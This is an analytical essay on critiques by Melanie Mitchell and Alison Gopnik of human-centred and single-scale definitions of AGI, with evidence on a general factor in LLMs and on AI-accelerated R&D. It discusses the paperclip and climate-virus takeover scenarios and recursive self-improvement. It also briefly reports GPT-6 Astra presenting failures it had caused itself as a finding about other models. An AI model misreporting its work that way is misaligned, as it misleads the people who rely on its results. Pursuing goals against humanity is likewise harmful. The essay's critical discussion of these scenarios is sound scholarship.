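# Melanie Mitchell, Alison Gopnik and the case against measuring artificial general intelligence by human standards

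## What did Mitchell argue about artificial general intelligence in 2024?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term, usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind both include it in their statements of purpose, and the British and American governments mention it in policy documents. Most definitions of AGI are anthropocentric, meaning they take human abilities as their standard. They often come with the single-scale view, which holds that every intelligent system can be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent. Some researchers who study human and animal minds object to anthropocentric definitions, the single-scale view, or both.

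Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, studies how people and machines draw analogies and form abstractions. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to converse, reason or act. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, argues that LLMs have more in common with print and libraries than with minds.

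In March 2024 Mitchell published a short essay in *Science*, *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024). She objected that AI practitioners and people who study cognition have very different ideas of what intelligence is, and that large companies and governments were making decisions based on speculation about AGI that rested mostly on intuition. She did not go so far as to call AGI impossible.

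### How the term changed

The founders of AI wanted machines with the general intelligence of a person and expected to have them soon. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with human general intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky defined general intelligence broadly, to include reading Shakespeare, telling jokes, greasing a car, playing office politics and having a fight.

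None of this happened on schedule, and for decades the AI systems that worked were narrow ones, each good for a single task or a small family of tasks. According to Mitchell's account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term AGI caught on among computer scientists who disliked this narrowing, which they saw in projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue. They wanted to study intelligence as a whole, independently of any one domain, an aim that was not defined in terms of humans.

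When the big companies adopted the term, they again defined it by comparison with humans, but left out some human abilities. Researchers had learned by then that a program that wins at chess is far easier to build than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing, and, as Mitchell tells it, they adjusted the definition accordingly. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, speaks of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", where "most" leaves room to exclude manual jobs. Neither definition requires a machine to grease a car or have a fight, as Minsky's did.

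One of the two company definitions covers whatever people can do with their minds, paid or unpaid, while the other covers only what people will pay for, so a system could meet it and still fail at a great deal that any child can do. Each involves a choice about which human abilities count. The main objection in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper that cites Mitchell on the lack of an agreed definition, is that such definitions are value-laden choices presented as technical ones. Despite the disagreement, people talk as if the meaning were settled. The same week Mitchell appeared on the American radio programme Science Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company knew how to build AGI as "traditionally understood".

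Scholars once thought that a machine would need general, human-level intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation, and they were wrong each time. Mitchell concludes from this history that human-level intelligence keeps turning out to be more complex than researchers expected. That is fair, but the same history also gives us reason to doubt claims that a machine can't have some ability without a human sort of mind.

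### The contrast with cognitive science

AI researchers often describe intelligence as something a single agent uses to achieve its goals. Mitchell quotes two well-known papers that take this view. One, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines general intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in many environments, and the other treats intelligence as a means of maximising reward. She grants that the description fits machines, since developers trained DeepMind's AlphaGo to win games of Go and OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict the next word.

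Mitchell thinks human intelligence is poorly described as a general power to optimise for a fixed goal. Cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence and no consensus on how much of it humans have. She writes that most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche, and cannot be raised or lowered as a single quantity. Human thinking also depends on the body, on emotions and on other people. Understanding others, coordinating with them and learning from them probably contributes more to a person's success than any individual "optimization power". People's goals also form over time, out of innate needs and the society around them, rather than being fixed from the start.

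This is mostly uncontroversial as a description of humans, but it is harder to apply to machines. Evidence that people think with the help of their bodies leaves open whether another kind of intelligence could work differently. Mitchell is careful to say only that many who study biological intelligence are skeptical that anyone can separate the "cognitive" part and capture it in a machine without a body, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can. But she then uses this account of humans to argue against two widely discussed predictions about AI, and there it has to support a stronger conclusion.

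### The paperclip machine

One prediction is that a very intelligent machine might destroy humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to produce paperclips, takes the instruction literally, seizes control of the Earth's resources and turns everything into paperclips. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has a variant in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a deadly virus because humans are the main obstacle.

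Mitchell answers that human intelligence does not work like this. She argues that more intelligence helps people better understand what others intend and what their own actions will cause, and they adjust their behaviour to suit. She quotes Katja Grace, who finds the idea of taking over the universe as a step towards almost any human goal laughable and asks why an AI's goals should be different.

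Part of this argument has merit. A machine able to outmanoeuvre every government on Earth would need an excellent understanding of people, so it would know that nobody wanted the planet made into paperclips. Any version of the story that depends on the machine misunderstanding people is therefore implausible. But a machine could know what people want without caring about it, just as a con artist understands his victims. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and Mitchell does not show otherwise in her essay.

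Mitchell infers restraint from understanding by analogy with how people behave. The analogy is awkward for her because she holds that innate needs and society form human goals. A machine with neither would lack what makes human goals as tame as they are, so her account of human intelligence seems, if anything, to give more reason to worry about the machine's goals.

A better reply to the paperclip machine came two days later from Bowen Xu, then a doctoral student at Temple University working on AGI, who disagreed with Mitchell. Xu thought she had based her picture of the field on its most famous names. Xu (2024), in *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"*, pointed out that in an older line of AGI research, a system is supposed to have several goals. Its designers do not settle them all beforehand, the system learns what they mean from its environment, and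 they can conflict and compete for limited resources, much as a person's do. The paperclip machine is not an AGI in that sense. This reply is better because it depends on how a system is built rather than on what humans are like, but it does not protect anyone from a system built differently.

### Self-improvement, and the evidence from 2026

The other prediction is recursive self-improvement, in which an AGI works on its own software, gets better at doing so, and soon far surpasses humans. Mitchell quotes a forecast of machines "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are". She argues that if human-level intelligence requires many different abilities working together, supported by a society and a culture, then the system's intelligence will probably not have "seamless access" to its software. People, similarly, cannot easily re-engineer their own brains or genes, but they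 have become more intelligent collectively, with computers, schools, libraries and the internet.

The point about many abilities working together is an argument that would apply to any system of that kind, biological or not. If intelligence is not a single quantity, a machine cannot increase it as one. The point about brains is a poor analogy, because nobody can copy a brain, or return it to an earlier state and run it again with one thing changed. Engineers routinely do both with AI systems, using code that AI systems can write.

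Mitchell ended her essay by comparing the science of AI to astrobiology, which also has to make predictions about something that nobody has seen and that might not exist. The comparison already fits self-improvement less well, because people have begun to measure it. The main source is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Lorica summarizes it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The data covered model performance (including unreleased models), computing power, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident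 that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (fixed sets of test items for scoring AI systems). It drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR warned that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. The published figure comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, so anyone who rejects the idea of measuring intelligence on a single scale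 has reason to question what has doubled.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a rough calculation of how much faster software must advance to double the pace of AI progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.) She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the software advances that get more out of that power. If AI speeds up only the software, the software has to advance more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. Doubling the total means going from two units to four, so if computing power still supplies one, software must supply three. Cotra estimates that software must advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range she widens to 2 to 3 because the measurements are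 uncertain.

Software advances, in turn, take researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments stays on its old course, output grows only as the square root of labour:

$$\text{speed-up in software} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up in labour}}$$

A speed-up of 2 to 3 times in software therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Because people find the easy ideas first, sustaining the faster pace takes more labour over time. Cotra guesses that the figure is now about 10, and Anthropic's staff, asked informally, say about 12.

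If ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, that gives some support to Mitchell's view that a clever machine cannot raise its intelligence just by thinking hard. The need for experiments and hardware limits progress. But AI supplies the extra labour, and better AI will supply more. Cotra says that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

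Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. In its October report on one of its newest models, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some components of the research, and humans remained involved. In late November the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may not contradict each other, because the article uses the phrase for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and a lab can have plenty of that before its overall pace changes much. An interview is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but this one is still a reason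 to rely less on the October finding.

Mitchell was arguing against the idea that a lone machine could raise its own intelligence by orders of magnitude. Nobody has observed this, and a doubled pace at one company falls far short of it. But she also gave the lack of seamless access as a reason to expect that machines would not get far in improving machines, and that reason has held up badly. Ordinary access seems to be enough, since an AI system writes some code, runs an experiment, looks at the result and tries again. Her remark about collectives has held up much better than her remark about brains. A company in which people and AI systems build the next AI system together is very much the kind of institution she had in mind when she wrote about schools and libraries, except that some of its members are now machines.

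### Bodies, societies and the meaning of "general"

Xu also disputed the argument from the body, agreeing that an individual's abilities depend on a body but denying that this counts against general intelligence. In AGI research, "general" means independent of any particular domain. A system may need specialised knowledge for each specialised problem, and may get that knowledge through whatever body or sensors it has, but its way of learning and managing knowledge stays the same. It is general because it can master a domain it has never encountered. Xu added that the concept of intelligence is abstracted from many cases (humans, animals, swarms, possibly aliens) and deliberately leaves out biological detail.

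Xu misreads Mitchell as saying that intelligence cannot exist in a machine. She reported skepticism and left the matter open. But the reply's main point is good, and it exposes a gap in her essay. She mentions that the people who coined the term wanted domain independence, but then criticises the companies' definitions instead. An objection to "any cognitive task that humans can do" does not apply to a definition that leaves humans out. Such a definition is vague, though, because it doesn't specify how many unfamiliar domains a system must master, or how well. Xu admitted that the field still lacked a clear and serious definition, was working on a formal one, and fully agreed with Mitchell on the need for a theory of intelligence.

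By March 2026, Mitchell had moved away from her earlier emphasis on the body. She said in an interview that she was agnostic on whether general intelligence requires one, and that humans owe their generality more to being embedded in a society than to anything in the individual mind. This position is easier to defend than the essay's, which emphasized both body and culture, and it is much less of an obstacle to general intelligence in machines. An LLM has no body, but it has learned from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for one another, and it interacts with people constantly when in use. Whether that makes it embedded in a society, or only something a society uses, depends on what kind of thing an LLM is.

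### Three claims that often travel together

People who cite Mitchell against AGI tend to have one of three claims in mind, and often all of them at once:

1. Humans are the wrong yardstick for machine intelligence.
2. There is no single scale of intelligence.
3. An individual mind is the wrong category for a language model.

None of these claims follows from the others. Legg and Hutter's definition makes no reference to humans but is still meant to rank every agent on one scale, so rejecting the human standard doesn't require rejecting a single scale. Someone could also compare machines with people one ability at a time and refuse to add up the results, which would keep the human standard without a single scale. And someone who thinks a language model is the same kind of thing as a library can still believe in a single scale for minds, since that scale wouldn't apply to libraries.

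In her 2024 essay, Mitchell argues firmly that there is no single scale of intelligence. She also says that a good part of human intelligence lies outside the individual brain. She does not say in the essay that an LLM is the wrong kind of thing to call intelligent.

Mitchell hardly argues against measuring AGI by human standards, and the word "anthropocentric" does not occur in her essay. Other writers use it, some of them to support the opposite conclusion. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* whose four authors ask readers to set aside "anthropocentric biases" and accept that AGI has already arrived. Mitchell relies on the human case throughout. When she doubts that intelligence can do without a body and a culture, or expects goals to grow milder as understanding improves, she treats humans as the model of what intelligence requires,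 and a critic could fairly call that anthropocentric too. Her objection to a single scale of intelligence holds up better against this criticism, because the idea that abilities are fitted to a niche applies as well to an octopus or a crow as it does to a person.

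## Can intelligence be ranked on a single scale?

Mitchell wrote in 2024 that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be raised or lowered. Gopnik goes further, arguing in a lecture announced by the Santa Fe Institute (2025) that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. She holds that there are several intelligences, and that being good at one makes a mind worse at another.

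### Trade-offs over a human life

Gopnik's main example is the tension between exploring and exploiting. Someone choosing where to eat can go back to a restaurant they know or try a new one that might be better or worse. People face the same choice when they look for an explanation. A narrow search makes small changes to the current idea and keeps whatever improves it, which is quick but can miss a much better idea that is very different. A broad search tries many unlikely ideas and wastes time on most of them. One of the best strategies in computer science is to start broad and gradually narrow the search. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) proposes that human development follows the same order.

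Young children are impulsive, unfocused and bad at planning, but they learn an enormous amount while adults feed and protect them. Adults are better at concentrating on a goal and reaching it. Older people specialize in caring for others and passing on culture. In *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, an interview on the Mindscape podcast, Gopnik compared human grandmothers to orca grandmothers, who lead the pod to food when it is scarce. She prefers this picture of different abilities at different ages to the idea of intelligence as "one magic thing" that people have more or less of.

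In one experiment from Gopnik's laboratory, preschoolers and adults chose which blocks to put on a machine. The researchers told them that some blocks would bring rewards and others losses, but not how to tell them apart. The rule combined two features, so black striped blocks might bring losses while white striped blocks and black spotted blocks brought rewards. After one loss, the adults quickly assumed that a single feature, such as the colour black, had caused it. They avoided every block with that feature, so they never saw the evidence that they were wrong. The preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

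Even here, who did better depends on the measure, since the children learned more but kept incurring penalties for the blocks they put on the machine. Gopnik also says that adults almost always beat children on laboratory tasks. She thinks this is partly because experimenters set participants a goal, which favours adults.

A single learner with limited time has to trade off searching widely against refining what it finds, but a group can do both. Honeybees have both scouts and workers, as Gopnik notes, and a company can run many copies of one AI model, some searching and others refining. A mind with far greater resources could also beat another mind at everything despite the trade-off, so the trade-off alone doesn't show that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale.

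### What "human-level" leaves open

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it whenever machines catch up, as they did with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another. It is arguably unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Humans, for example, pick up language easily but struggle with abstract logic. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why humans rather than apes should be the standard.

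The vagueness does the most damage to a single scale. Take an invented human and an invented machine with these scores out of 100:

| | Puzzles | Factual recall | Kitchen work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Machine | 90 | 95 | 10 |

With equal weights the machine is ahead by 65 to 63.3, but the ranking can change without either of them getting better or worse at any task. If kitchen work counts double, the human is ahead by 70 to 51.25. The human takes the lead once kitchen work counts just over 6% more than each of the other tasks. Multiplying the three equally weighted scores and taking the cube root lets one very low score drag down the total, and the human then wins by 60 to 44.

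Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any precise overall score is arbitrary, because for every formula, another that is about as plausible gives a very different answer. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the related point that choosing the weights is a choice of values. A restaurant owner and a lawyer could agree on every score and still disagree about who ranks higher, and further testing would not settle their disagreement.

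The argument about weights applies only when each side does better on at least one task. A later machine that scored 95 on all three tasks would rank above this human under any positive weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Some comparisons therefore hold under any reasonable weighting, and a machine could in principle rank above humans under all of them. They expect humans to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture, but that is a prediction about technology and doesn't follow from the argument about weights.

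### Two ways to fix the weights

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid the choice by testing an agent on everything. Their measure adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most.

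But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose the shortest program for some environment takes 10 bits on one reference machine and 30 on another. The environment's weight is then $2^{-10}$ on the first and $2^{-30}$ on the second, about a million times smaller.

Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent following a computable policy, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the best possible score. They chose a machine on which the shortest programs generate environments that permanently withhold reward from any agent that departs from that policy. Even an agent that does nothing can then score close to the maximum. A more natural reference machine might avoid this problem, but there is no agreed account of what makes a machine natural. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore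 still requires someone to choose the weights by choosing a machine.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, took the opposite approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced his ARC puzzles. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. No system can do well on every possible task, so the measure has to be limited to a certain range of tasks. Chollet argues that this must be the range of human tasks, because people can only set and assess tasks that mean something to them. He acknowledges that human abilities aren't universal. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points but poor at finding the longest one.

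This is a good practical defence of an anthropocentric definition. It gives people a reason to test machines on human tasks, but not to think that intelligence is absent elsewhere. It also doesn't produce a unique ranking, because puzzles, recall and kitchen work are all human tasks, and the ranking still depends on how much weight each one gets. Chollet's own formula includes a term for the subjective value of each task.

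### Are humans general at all?

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, denies that humans are a good example of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder and others, argues that people are specialists who seem general to themselves because they judge by the problems they can think of. It proposes that AI should instead aim for a system that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. This definition still measures AI against humans, and people would have to agree on what is "important".

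Hassabis had already answered LeCun's view in a December 2025 post on X, where he said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain or a large AI model can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

He is right that a system can fall short of universal without being narrow. Humans can learn chess, surgery and Portuguese, which a chess program can't. But the ability to learn anything "in principle" is a threshold, so it can't be used to rank the systems that meet it. Those systems differ in how much time and data they need for each task, and somebody again has to decide how much each task counts before those differences can be combined into one number.

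### The evidence for a common factor

The argument so far is mostly about definitions, and the best reply to it is empirical. If abilities rise and fall together, almost any weighting of them will give the same ranking.

In humans, different mental abilities go together to a considerable extent. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Krakauer (2026) reviews the evidence since then in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health. Different sets of tests give nearly the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95.

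This evidence shows that Gopnik is wrong if she means that human abilities are unrelated to one another. But her argument doesn't depend on that claim, because she compares children with adults, while *g* describes differences among people who are usually of similar age. *g* also doesn't have to be a single capacity in the brain, since tests that each draw on an overlapping mixture of many abilities would produce the same kind of correlations.

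AI models show the pattern more strongly than people do. Krakauer found that one dimension accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Larger samples give lower but still high figures. A 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac, summarized in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), put the share at 65.6%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models.

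The newest figures come from Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. Of 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, including four meant to resemble paid work. Among those 96, one dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

A percentage like this is largely another way of reporting how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the leading dimension's share is

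$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

The average correlation in Zhu's data is 0.79, which for twelve tests gives about 81%, close to the measured figure.

Part of the correlation reflects the passage of time, as newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor, and correcting for it cuts that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to about 60%. The same kind of correction lowers the figure in Krakauer's data from 90% to 77%, so much of the correlation remains. Krakauer also reports a fall to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards and suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but that figure rests on only four models. Zhu's later and much larger sample shows little sign of a sharp fall.

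One number doesn't capture everything, though. Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. Three factors gave somewhat better predictions than one with the linear methods that fit best, but a single factor did better with another family of methods.

### Would the same scale fit humans?

A single number is therefore a decent summary of how AI models differ from one another. That doesn't mean it can also place a person on the same scale, because correlations ignore average levels. Suppose that two older versions of the invented machine scored 80, 85 and 8, and 70, 75 and 6. One dimension accounts for all the variation among the three machines. Yet the best of them scores only 10 in the kitchen, and whether it ranks above the human still depends on the weights.

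Real models partly resemble this example. The AI systems in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) had ability profiles of much the same shape and differed mainly in their overall level. Their strongest abilities included language and memory for facts, while their weakest included planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, which human infants acquire early.

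Krakauer gives several reasons why models might be so alike. They learn from overlapping text, developers build each one to improve on the last, and companies work to raise their scores on the same known benchmarks. A sample of people is not produced this way. A common factor among models could come from a shared general ability or from this shared history.

A single scale for humans and machines would require test scores to mean the same thing for both. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this doesn't establish human-level AGI. At best, IQ scores correlate with a wider set of abilities in humans, and we can't assume that they do in machines.

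### Jagged intelligence and real work

Jagged intelligence is a mix of very strong and surprisingly weak abilities that differs from the human pattern. The weaknesses have changed as models have improved. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, which he defines here as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He writes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

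Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, looked for such gaps by giving models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

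The November results included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects from a person.

Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so one bad result can move an average by several points.

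The order of the leading models also depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index and set a record on the mathematics benchmarks, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Differences like these are compatible with a strong common factor. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it does little to distinguish one professional from another because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, an index can separate weak models from strong ones and still be a poor guide to the differences among the best.

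In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, even though they found it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect AI to have the most impact, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and it deliberately leaves out others, such as government and real estate. A programmer could accept that ranking and still choose another model.

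## Are language models minds or cultural technologies?

Gopnik thinks a language model isn't the kind of thing that can be more or less intelligent, so she rejects the assumption behind ranking language models against people. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen told her, in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, that OpenAI's GPT-5 would beat him on an economics test. She replied, "Who knows more, you or the UC Berkeley library?" The library holds far more economics than Cowen does, but nobody would call it the better economist.

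Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology, a means of passing on and reorganising what people have produced, like writing, print or a library. If she is right, asking whether a model is smarter than a person is a category mistake, which better tests wouldn't fix. Models can still be important on her view. She told Cowen that a kitten is an intelligent agent but probably won't change the world much, whereas print did.

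### Prices, elections and text

Gopnik developed the idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Their paper in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), also compares models to markets, bureaucracies and elections. It calls these institutions social technologies because they help very large numbers of people coordinate.

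Such institutions work partly by discarding information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarises economic facts that no individual could keep track of. If a mine closes and copper becomes more expensive, a plumber uses less copper without knowing about the mine, and nobody could tell from the price alone that a mine had closed. Gross domestic product summarises an economy in the same way, and an election result summarises millions of opinions. Farrell and colleagues call these summaries "lossy", meaning that they are incomplete and selective, and that nobody can recover the original from them. The missing information can matter a great deal. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

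On this view a language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of text. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains how the summary comes about. A model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a passage, and training adjusts the model to make the text that people really wrote as probable as possible. If $q(x)$ is how often the continuation $x$ occurs in the training text and $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it, training pushes up

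$$\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$$

which is largest when $p$ equals $q$. So if writers continue a sentence one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, the ideal model gives those continuations 70% and 30%. A model also treats similar passages as if they were alike. This lets it respond sensibly to a prompt that nobody has written before, but it also loses detail.

People can do more with a language model's summary than with a price or a library catalogue. They can have the model turn ornate prose into plain language, or write a new letter in the style of many old ones. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models might reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual could see.

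They think chatbots mislead people by talking like a person, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. We already speak of markets and states as if they were agents. They argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi thinks worrying about models growing into uncontrollable AGI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He adds that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

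But the authors also concede there is "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system could not become an intelligent agent, since human brains manage it. An agent in their sense perceives and acts on a changing world, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. In March 2025 they thought all artificial systems were very far from this, and that making language models larger would not bring them closer. Their argument is therefore about systems that "simply sample and generate text and images", and it could become outdated if developers built systems differently.

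### Children, teapots and blickets

The experimental evidence for the framing is from 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguished imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. They predicted that language models would be good at imitation and worse at innovation.

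In one problem, the task was to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help here, while the teapot's round base can be traced. As a comparison, the researchers also asked which object goes best with a compass, expecting the answer to be the ruler. They tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults on a series of such problems. They then gave the text of the problems to five language models, six times per problem to cover every order of the options.

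| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together (%) | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored 8.9%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. The association between ruler and compass was apparently strong enough to make the wrong answer more likely, much as the theory predicts.

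GPT-4 is harder for the theory to explain. It trailed the adults by a wide margin but the children by only 9.3 points. If GPT-4's answers and the children's are treated as independent samples, that gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a May 2023 version of *Imitation versus Innovation*, which did not yet include GPT-4, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) called models "much less capable than both adults and children" at finding a new tool. By October they had changed the phrase to "less capable than humans". They could not tell whether GPT-4 did better because its training included images or because of feedback from human raters.

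The other experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes a single blicket is enough and sometimes it takes a combination, so a child has to learn both the kind of rule and which blocks matter. The made-up word and unfamiliar machine were meant to keep participants from relying on what they had heard before. Four-year-olds experimented with the blocks and worked out the rule. The researchers described the children's results in words to several language models and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to infer the right kind of rule, but the paper gives no percentages for this part.

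The models could not choose which blocks to try, so the task tested their ability to draw conclusions from evidence, not to explore. Some models also cited the laboratory's earlier articles as the source of their answers, so the task was more familiar to them than the researchers had intended. Yiu and colleagues also tested two reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards for their actions. They thought such systems were closer in principle to how children learn, but found them extremely limited in practice.

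The paper also explains what success would have meant. If a model trained only on the statistics of language can do something, the authors reason, that suggests people could learn to do it by imitation. This is a sensible way to use a language model as a scientific instrument, but if a developer also trains the model in some other way, its success no longer shows what text alone can teach.

### Reward instead of imitation

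Cowen's main complaint was that the *Science* article had ignored reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The article does mention them, in one sentence about how their work usually begins from a dialogue with a human user. Gopnik told him that they "work the same way that all the other models work", by finding patterns in the steps people wrote down when they solved problems and reproducing those patterns elsewhere. She said she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen answered that they already did so in biology. She was skeptical that they would produce new insights, but also said, "We'll actually see what happens."

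Her description leaves out reinforcement learning, an important part of how developers now train these systems. A model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A model scored by human raters, as in the training that Farrell and colleagues discuss, may learn to please people, whereas one scored by a program that checks proofs is rewarded for producing valid ones.

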